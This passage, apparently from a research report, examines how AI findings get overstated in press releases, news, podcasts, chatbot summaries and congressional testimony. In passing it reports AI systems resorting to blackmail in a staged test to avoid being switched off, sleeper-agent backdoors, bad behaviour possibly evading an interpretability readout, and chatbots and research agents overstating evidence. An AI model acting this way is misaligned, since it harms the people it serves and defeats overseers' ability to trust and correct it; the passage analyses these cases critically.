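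The results also depend on which outlets are chosen. Benefits dominated in 58% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s articles but in only 29% of the *Washington Post*'s. The *Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and if each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead costs by only 42% to 40%. All three newspapers charge for access, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that most people get their news from free websites. It adds that many larger studies pool several decades of reporting, so their averages include a good deal of outdated material.

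The researchers also coded different things. The British team recorded what prompted each article and whom it quoted, but an article prompted by a product launch can still be hostile. Vicsek and colleagues call coverage hype only if it uses grandiose language and its volume is rising, so a newspaper can repeat a company's claims without meeting the definition if the volume of coverage isn't rising. Magalhães and Smit found critical reporting that still presented AI as unavoidable, which Magalhães says served the interests of the large technology companies.

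Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of the 52 articles quoting only people with a stake in the product mainly stressed benefits. The share was 46% when journalists also quoted other people, and 12% in the 41 articles that quoted nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that calling an independent expert makes an article more critical, because the topic also affects whom journalists quote. A journalist writing about police surveillance may never need to speak to the company that made the software, while an article about a launch usually begins with the company. Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the *New York Times* and 7% of those in the *Wall Street Journal* mainly stressed drawbacks.

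None of this measures accuracy. Vicsek and colleagues chose not to distinguish benefits that an article called possible from those it called certain, so changing every "may" to "will" would not affect their figures. Negative articles can also overstate what AI can do, as many of the blackmail headlines did, or understate it. Some articles in the Vicsek sample presented AI's slow progress as good news for workers, and only five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release.

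*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* is based on more than 50 articles from major publications, and it counts 19 problems in a single *New York Times* article about AI in schools. The researchers began the analysis because they had noticed many articles misleading readers in similar ways, so their list is a good guide to the kinds of errors that can occur but can't show how common they are.

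The press release for the study by Vicsek and colleagues itself overstated the findings. Its headline, Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology* (2026), makes a causal claim about the future of AI. The researchers coded newspaper articles and cited a theory that expectations influence investment and policy, but they did not measure any effect of the coverage on AI or compare it with the effect of the technology.

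### Briefings for professionals

Lawyers, doctors and managers often learn about research from publications that tell them what it means for their work. Katherine Forrest and Scott Caravello explain the J-space paper in *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, an episode of the AI podcast from the American law firm Paul, Weiss. They describe the lens and the experiments fairly well, and Caravello says clearly that the researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

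Forrest then builds up to a stronger claim. She first says that "some have felt" that such a workspace is a preliminary condition for potential consciousness. A few sentences later, she says the mechanism "does start to resemble at least a precondition of consciousness". She ends with "We don't know where it's going, but it's a precondition." Within a single answer, and just after hearing the main caveat, she drops the kind of qualifiers that Latour and Woolgar saw disappear over years of citations. Whether a workspace is a precondition depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and the experiments do not test that.

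Later Caravello mentions that words connected with empathy appeared in the workspace while the model was reading a user's message. Forrest replies that empathy seems to her "some form of phenomenal consciousness", the kind of consciousness the researchers had set aside. The lens had shown only that the model was more likely to write such words. Caravello calls the paper the "last nail in the coffin" for the idea that these systems just predict the next word. The model still produces its answer one token at a time, and the paper concerns how much it works out before each token.

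The hosts also quote IBM's article on the research, which calls the lens "an objective window into the LLM's thought process", and repeat its comparison between faking the contents of the workspace and faking your own CAT scan in real time. Bergmann's IBM article was the most precise of the summaries of the J-space paper compared earlier, but the podcast took its boldest lines. Forrest says that the lens is imperfect and misses a lot. She does not mention Anthropic's warning that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, which is what a company would most need to know before accepting a clean readout as evidence that its AI system is honest.

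Professional summaries can report a finding without broadening it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 100 clinical articles with their summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists write for other doctors. The summaries' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles'. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it was a generic (a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"), if it put a result in the present tense when the researchers had used the past, or if it recommended an action when the researchers had only described a result.

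*Journal Watch* writers know the subject, and their readers might notice a mistake. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that university press offices and marketing departments have stronger incentives to exaggerate. The *Journal Watch* summaries covered clinical research, so they are only indirect evidence about how doctors learn about AI.

### What chatbots do to a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee collected the *Journal Watch* summaries to compare them with chatbots' summaries. They had ten language models write 4,900 summaries. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest summarized full clinical articles. Of the three prompts they used, one simply asked for a summary, one asked the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The researchers then applied the same test for broad conclusions.

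The clearest comparison uses 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Summaries with a broad conclusion, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
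| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. It roughly doubled the odds across the models tested with both prompts, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect of asking for accuracy to the way people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but they have not tested this explanation.

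With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed three, while LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed two. Broadening a finding about AI could overstate what AI can do if the original result was a success, or understate it if the result was a failure.

Some of the study's numbers are easy to misread. Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion. That figure is an odds ratio. Broad conclusions appeared in 89 in 100 of the summaries and 20 in 100 of the abstracts, so they were about four and a half times as common in the summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the usual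 threshold for significance.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but advises readers to treat its conclusions with caution, and notes that its definition of overgeneralisation is specific. Some of the changes the study counts are slight. An abstract stated that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated", which the study counts as broader. Other changes would matter to a patient. Researchers reported that a drug called dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option". Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader statements went beyond the source, not whether they were true.

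Utrecht University, where Peters works, announced the study in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, which claimed that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. This exaggerates the finding, because the figure comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3, with the prompt that asked for accuracy, and it describes broader conclusions, which are not necessarily inaccurate.

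Models may broaden findings partly because they rate broad statements as more convincing than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated generic conclusions higher than either lay readers or scientists did. ChatGPT-5's responses expressed a preference for generics in reporting science, while the people in the study clearly disliked them.

### Tests on newer models

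Later studies suggest that the problem has persisted, but they measure it differently. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied certainty instead of scope. They asked five models, most of them small, to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and to rewrite them as if for the *New York Times*. Another language model then judged which version of each finding sounded more certain.

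Even simple paraphrasing changed the stated certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings, depending on the model. Rewriting the findings as news changed more of them, up to 75% for a small Gemini 3.1 model and for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures include findings that became less certain, but most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In the news versions, Claude and Gemini used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which are common in science journalism and omit the original hedges.

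The judge's verdicts matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did, but the 129 people who rated a sample agreed only weakly with one another. How certain a claim sounds depends partly on the reader, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Belem and colleagues also used 800 sentences from radiology reports. One report listed a chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for what an X-ray showed. Qwen3, a small open model, paraphrased this as a definite cause, which might lead a doctor to treat the wrong illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters when findings pass through several AI tools, for instance when one chatbot summarises an article that another helped to write.

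The two studies have conflicting implications for which settings to use. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models drew broad conclusions much less often when set to pick the most probable token at each step, and recommend this setting to users. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made models distort certainty more, mostly by overstating it. The setting may narrow the scope of a statement while making it sound more definite, or the models may have changed between the studies.

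AI summaries can misreport a finding without exaggerating it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists mistakes in summaries of an AI paper. That paper found that models that judge text score their own writing too highly for coherence and conciseness. Gemini's summary said the inflated scores were for informativeness and faithfulness instead. A reader could not detect the error from the wording, because the false sentence is as specific as the true one.

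Many people now ask AI systems for reports based on dozens of sources instead of a summary of one paper. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven such systems. They call a claim "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and a second searched them for exceptions and contrary results. A language model then compared the claim with all the evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

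One report concluded that generating images from tokens, as language models generate text, looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its sources included a paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, human judges preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table showed that Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. A fact-checker who looked only for supporting evidence would have approved the report's claim.

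On the largest set of questions, about 27% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or higher, a level the researchers consider materially misleading. The figure was about 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claims that scored 5 were rare. Claude had been the most faithful family in the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, but the OpenAI models did better here, so a model's record with single papers may not predict how it handles many papers at once. The scale measures only claims that are too strong, so the scores can't show whether the systems also understate their evidence.

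AI systems can miss a paper's caveats because they never read that far. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited but still did better than most systems, so this habit can't be the main reason the systems differ. Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on papers from a small set of journals. In some fields, the model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where authors tend to put their doubts.

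## Effects on how people judge the risks of AI

Studies of press releases, newspapers and chatbot summaries compare one text with another. They can show that a claim became stronger on its way to the public, but not that anybody believed it. Researchers study belief through experiments and surveys. In an experiment, they randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, so any later difference between the groups comes from the text or from chance. In a survey, they ask people what they think without controlling what they have read. Psychologists have been running experiments on claims about the brain for almost twenty years, but AI researchers have only begun to do the same for claims about language models.

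### Pictures of the brain

When brain imaging became common, newspapers started printing coloured scans beside stories about love, lying and belief in God. In 2005 Eric Racine and colleagues used the term neurorealism for treating an experience as real or objective because a scan shows something. A headline that offers a lens readout as proof that Claude has thoughts follows the same pattern. *Contemporary neuroscience in the media* (Racine, Waldman and colleagues, 2010) examined print coverage of neuroscience more broadly. Both studies analysed articles and did not measure their effect on readers.

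*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007) tested whether brain images make scientific claims more convincing. In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles, one with no picture, one with a bar chart and one with a brain scan. The articles contained bad reasoning, such as the argument that watching television improves mathematical skill because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Students thought the reasoning made more sense when a scan accompanied it, with an effect size of 0.26 standard deviations. In the second experiment, 128 students rated the reasoning 0.20 standard deviations higher with a scan than with an equally colourful map of brain activity, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain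 scans. Those who also saw a picture of a brain agreed more that scans could serve as lie detectors, the largest effect of the three at 0.40.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the result but couldn't reproduce it. They ran the third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total. When they pooled their data with the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points originally. A picture of a brain therefore does little or nothing to make readers accept a conclusion.

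McCabe and Castel described the effects they found as small to medium. Michael and colleagues list writers who made much stronger claims when citing them, including one in a medical journal who warned that brain images "can be extremely misleading" and others who concluded that "clearly people are too easily convinced".

### Irrelevant neuroscience in words

A related experiment has held up better. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of well-known psychological effects, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the result, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuitry, which doesn't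 help explain it. Novices and neuroscience students found the bad explanations more satisfying with this addition, but neuroscience experts did not.

Michael and colleagues repeated this too, in five experiments with 797 people, and here they confirmed the original result. The brain sentence raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a later paper from Weisberg's group, found that a plain reference to the brain had as much effect as technical terms. It also found that people comparing two explanations could usually pick the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned the brain.

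The newest replication had more mixed results. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the sentence about the brain lowered the good explanation's score from 0.83 to 0.28 and raised the bad one's from −0.04 to 0.07. This was a teaching exercise with a single item, and the results varied a lot from year to year. In the team's online study, with 430 people and 18 items, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise.

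Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pools 60 such experiments. The overall effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was 0.28 when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it, but 0.09 when they said whether they agreed with the conclusion. Neuroscience seems to make people feel that they understand something without changing their minds much. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman found that people credit neuroscience that fits what they already believe.

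Technical language in general may have a similar effect. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Participants found explanations with jargon harder to understand but more satisfying, because they assumed the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. The effect shrank when people first tried to explain the phenomenon themselves.

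These results suggest that a story that mentions features, vectors or a workspace inside a model will probably feel like a better explanation of the model's behaviour than the same story without them, especially to readers who know little about AI. It may not persuade readers who already disagreed. The jargon experiments also complicate the usual complaint about describing models in mental terms, because "linearly readable information" may impress readers as much as "thoughts".

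### Mental descriptions and trust

Few researchers have directly tested how describing AI in mental terms affects people. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products, written in either human or plain technical terms, and asked how far they would trust each product. Overall, people trusted the products no more when the descriptions made them sound human, though the answers varied with the type of product. The experiment doesn't settle whether research announcements have an effect, because choosing a product is different from reading that Claude has functional emotions. But it is evidence against the idea that any mental word raises trust.

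The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative minds and agents "intuitively vivid", but says that researchers still need to test whether this wording causes people to misjudge risks.

Older evidence shows that people who work with data can be too impressed by a tool for looking inside a model. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more. The participants used two tools that show how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. These tools predate the methods now used on language models, and most of the models involved were far simpler. But data scientists are much more like an AI laboratory's audience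 than psychology students are, and the study shows that general technical training doesn't protect people the way neuroscience expertise protected Weisberg's experts.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that warnings from companies and researchers about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

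Hoes and Gilardi took real news headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The first experiment used a single question, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that the answers might mix likelihood with seriousness, so in the later experiments they asked participants to rate separately how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

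Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | p | Adjusted p |
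|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

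The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments, because with that many tests some would look significant by chance.

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts. The exception is the drop in seriousness in the second experiment, which is the largest change in the table and narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 people in a third experiment and found no drop. Working back from that experiment's p-value gives a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as 0.42 points is unlikely.

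Hoes and Gilardi changed the wording of their result a little as they publicised it. They wrote in their abstract that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks than existential ones. People did rate the immediate harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the two kinds of harm about equally serious if they happened. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Hoes wrote that people prioritise current threats "over sci-fi doom". The essay accepts the finding but objects to the phrase, which makes it sound as though participants found the idea silly when they had only given it a low rating for likelihood.

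The experiments do not test the distraction argument as it applies to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that governments, funders and regulators could still neglect present harms because of extinction warnings, even if individual readers do not. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. Testing for this effect on institutions would mean studying budgets and agendas, not headlines.

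Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Consistent with the ratings, they argue that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, while warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action. Trippenbach and Scala are campaigners at the Seismic Foundation with a practical interest in which messages work, so their study is better evidence about persuasion than about which risks are larger.

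All these experiments varied the topic of the text. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether people who read "AI resorts to blackmail in 96% of cases" form different beliefs from people who read "in 96 of 100 runs of one staged scenario". Testing that difference in wording would provide better evidence about the effects of overclaims than the experiments above, and it would be cheap, because researchers could show each headline to a random half of an ordinary online panel.

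### Who thinks chatbots are conscious

The share of people who think AI is conscious depends heavily on what the survey asks. Comșa reviews several surveys. In one, most participants attributed some consciousness to GPT-3, an early language model, but also to a robot vacuum cleaner. In another, most Americans said there was some possibility that language models have subjective experience. In a representative sample of US adults, about 20% said that sentient AI already exists. People still attribute much less sentience to AI than to animals and other living things.

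Consciousness research at AI companies can't explain the 20%, because the answers date from 2023, three years before the J-space paper and the "hidden mind" headlines. Chatbots' own answers are also an unlikely source. In March 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the question with an unqualified no, and many other systems gave similar replies, which Comșa attributes to their training. Films, fluent conversation and the habit of talking to machines are all possible sources, but the surveys can't separate their effects.

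The evidence is mixed on whether people who see a mind in a chatbot trust it more. Studies that Comșa cites link such beliefs to longer and more meaningful conversations, greater openness to manipulation, and a tendency to blame the AI when something goes morally wrong. But Clara Colombatto and colleagues found in 2025 that people who attributed more consciousness to AI were, if anything, less willing to follow its advice. Perhaps they assume a conscious adviser has its own interests, or is emotional and so less reliable. A headline about Claude's feelings might therefore make some readers both more attached to it and more wary of its judgement.

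### What the public expects from AI

People outside the AI field don't consistently expect more or less of AI than people inside it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risk scenarios, from bias to war and extinction. The voters rated the risks more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and wanted slower AI development.

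On capability, by contrast, the US public expects less of AI than Anthropic's staff do. Anthropic polled both groups in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's employees have a financial interest in AI's progress, and those who responded may be more enthusiastic about AI than those who didn't. But employees also see models before the public does.

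Years of coverage that supposedly hypes AI have not left most Americans expecting more of it than its makers do. A survey can't establish whether the coverage has had little effect or sceptical coverage has outweighed it, because nobody knows what the same people would have believed if they had read different news.

Comparing people who have read a story with people who haven't doesn't show whether the story changed anyone's views. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people worry about AI before a story about blackmail appears. Half of them read it, as do a quarter of the other 600. That makes 350 readers, of whom 200 (57%) are worried, and 650 non-readers, of whom 200 (31%) are worried. A survey would find worry almost twice as common among readers, although the story changed nobody's mind. Real readers do differ in this way. Pei and colleagues found that people who follow science news every day rated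 the same story 0.47 points higher on a five-point scale than people who never do.

Running the same survey before and after a big story is better, but other things can also change people's opinions in those weeks. Someone who becomes more impressed with AI in November may have seen a headline or started using a new model at work.

Experiments avoid these problems, but they measure the effect of additional headlines on people who have already seen hundreds. McCabe and Castel noted that their students had seen many brain scans in the press before the experiment, so even the group without a picture had prior exposure. The same applies to Hoes and Gilardi's control group in 2024. A shift of a quarter of a point after five headlines could fade by the next morning or add up over years, and none of the three experiments followed people long enough to tell.

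### When a weak argument leads to a true belief

An overclaim can still turn out to be true. Someone who read in 2025 that AI will blackmail people to survive might have concluded that AI agents would soon start harming outsiders. The blackmail experiment didn't show that, but in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems, so the reader was right. An underclaim can likewise lead to a sound decision. A manager who took the "collapse" of models on Apple's reasoning puzzles to mean that AI cannot reason was wrong, but would have been right to refuse to let a chatbot carry out a long checklist unsupervised, because models still make mistakes on long, simple procedures.

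Researchers can check a belief about capability by testing a model, at least for that model and that task, but beliefs about extinction are much harder to check. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%. A member of the public who says 1% or 20% disagrees with that researcher, but no past cases show which of them is closer. A study that calls the public's fears exaggerated is therefore usually comparing them with expert opinion.

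People's reasons for holding a true belief determine what will change it. Someone who fears AI because they think it blackmails people to stay switched on will be reassured to hear that newer Claude models score zero on the blackmail test, but someone who knows what the test measured will want to see how those models behave in a cybersecurity exercise with a live internet connection.

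## Use of the claims in lawmaking and regulation

Lawmakers learn about AI findings from the news, but also from letters, testimony and briefings by people who want something from them. An inflated finding can therefore reach an official document without passing through a newspaper. It can also be cited there without having influenced any decision, because politicians and lobbyists look for evidence that supports what they already want. If officials adopted a policy before researchers published a finding, the finding can't be the reason for the policy.

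### The claim that the black box was solved

People call a language model a "black box" because nobody can fully explain why it produces a given output. In late 2023 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told the American and British governments that this was no longer a problem.

Shortly after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, critics feared that its broad definitions would hold back open-source models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 November, McNamara (2023) announced in *Open Source AI* that he and others had written to Biden about this. In the letter, the firm behind it acknowledged that safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm sent the same sentence to an inquiry into language models by a committee of the House of Lords,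 the upper chamber of the British Parliament.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes both texts and places the British submission after the letter. The page is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop companies from building superhuman AI. UK Parliament's page for the inquiry, *Large language models*, gives 5 September 2023 as the deadline for evidence, so if that order is right, the committee accepted the submission late.

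Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a forum of US senators on 6 December, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). He opened the statement by complaining that people who predict disaster offer "minimal or no data", but he cited no research for his own claim.

Casado's argument relied on the claim that researchers had solved the black box problem. He compared open AI models to open-source software, which is safer because thousands of people can read each line and spot the flaws. But reading a language model's parameters, unlike reading code, does not reveal how the model works, so the comparison was much weaker unless researchers had solved that problem.

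The problem of interpreting language models remained unsolved. In October 2023 Anthropic had published a result on sparse autoencoders, which it later summarised as recovering interpretable features "from a small one-layer transformer" (a transformer is the usual design of a language model). Commercial models have dozens of layers. More than a year later, Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, published a long paper on problems that were still unsolved.

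Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Casado conceded the point when pressed. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, said that he hadn't proofread it and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect". Yudkowsky and Soares know of nobody who told either government about the error.

### Did interpretability publicity invite it?

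Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who later co-wrote the paper on open problems, put some of the blame on the way Anthropic presents its interpretability work. He did so in May 2024, on the day the company released the paper with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Before the release, he had listed ten things the paper might achieve and given each a probability. The probabilities added up to an expected 3.74 achievements, and by his count the paper achieved three. It included proofs of concept for useful tasks, but did not show that autoencoders could find and remove a harmful behaviour better than other methods.

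Casper objected to sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which generalize from selected examples. He also pointed out that Anthropic publishes without peer review, that its employees promote each paper with many posts, and that a *New York Times* article appeared at the same time as this paper. He thought this publicity had real consequences, such as the claim that the black box had been solved.

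Other researchers replied that the investors were responsible for the error, and one accused their firm of lying to governments. Anthropic's paper has a section on how hard it is to tell whether the features capture what matters, and Chris Olah, who led the work, told the *Times* that many challenges remained. Casper called these points fair, but still thought the misconception must have come from somewhere. He asked researchers to write in ways that made their statements harder to misuse, and admitted that this would take extra effort.

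The dates weaken his case, because the sentences he criticised appeared six months after the letter to Biden. Only earlier publicity could have influenced the letter, and the earlier finding concerned a tiny model. But Olah also told the *Times* that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", which an investor could easily shorten to "solved".

### What the officials concluded

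The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not accept the claim. In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, it explained that people call the process a black box because they can't always trace how an input leads to an output. It listed this among the reasons to doubt that anyone should use language models in critical infrastructure soon.

The committee did cite Andreessen Horowitz on another subject, its warning that large AI companies might use speculative risks to obtain a "government-protected cartel". It also recommended rules that would not stifle low-risk open models, which is close to what the firm wanted, but several others among the 41 witnesses had also argued for competition and openness. The committee rejected the light regulation the firm preferred. It called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models and said it was naive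 to rely on voluntary commitments.

At the end of the Senate forum, Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that open-source competition could help with safety if the leading developers became more open, and that Congress must create and enforce guardrails.

American policy later moved towards the firm's position. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) describes a shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and lists China's rapid progress among the causes. China's progress is a more plausible cause than a sentence that officials had already declined to repeat.

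### The blackmail test at a hearing on China

On 25 June 2025, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why the United States must lead in AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, submitted a written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), and then answered questions. The same claims therefore exist in two versions from that day, the statement and the hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025).

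| Subject | Clark's written statement | Spoken at the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| The blackmail test | "We elicited this behavior in an extreme experimental situation" | Neal Dunn: "my computer could turn on me and use my banking data" |
| "Sleeper agents" | Some risks "can be difficult to test for" | Clark: the spread of Chinese models "represents a potential security threat" |
| Very powerful AI | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Clark: "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" |

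Dunn, a Republican from Florida, was more careful than many headline writers in stressing that the blackmail was an experiment, though he wasn't sure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. He went too far when he applied the finding to his own computer, because the test was set in a fictional company and showed nothing about home computers or bank details.

Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better. Clark gave a better answer in his written statement, where he said that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi agrees that companies should publish such tests but points out that publishing them is no reason to stop worrying.

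He then asked whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", behaving normally for six months and then changing. Clark said yes and described Anthropic's research. The researchers had put the hidden behaviour into the model themselves, showing that a developer could do this and that others would struggle to detect it. Clark estimated that checking one model would take an Anthropic team a month. The research is not evidence that a Chinese developer has done this, and Clark called the threat only "potential", but the exchange used a study of Anthropic's own models as a reason to fear Chinese ones.

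Clark drew a similar conclusion from the blackmail test, writing that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The experiment doesn't support that contrast, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often than China's DeepSeek-R1 did. Clark gave more relevant evidence in an appendix, reporting that an updated R1 refused four of 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. That sample is small, though, and the Claude models still answered about half of the questions.

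Clark used the blackmail test to support two recommendations, tighter controls on chip exports to China and more federal testing of models. Both policies were older than the test. By Clark's account, the export restrictions began in President Trump's first term, and Anthropic had signed a voluntary testing agreement with the government in August 2024. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that he was already working on a bill to require that highly capable AI be safe. Both men could use the blackmail test as a vivid example for positions they held before the hearing.

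The hearing may still have affected the committee's mood. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said he suspected that what they had heard that day had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a report on the hearing, praised the members for asking questions that seemed to show they understood the technology. Fear and understanding can both influence later votes, but the transcript can't show whether they did.

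### Capability measures in testimony

Clark also gave Congress a single figure for China's progress, writing that both versions of DeepSeek-R1 were about six months behind the American frontier at release on some of the tests Anthropic uses for abilities that matter to national security.

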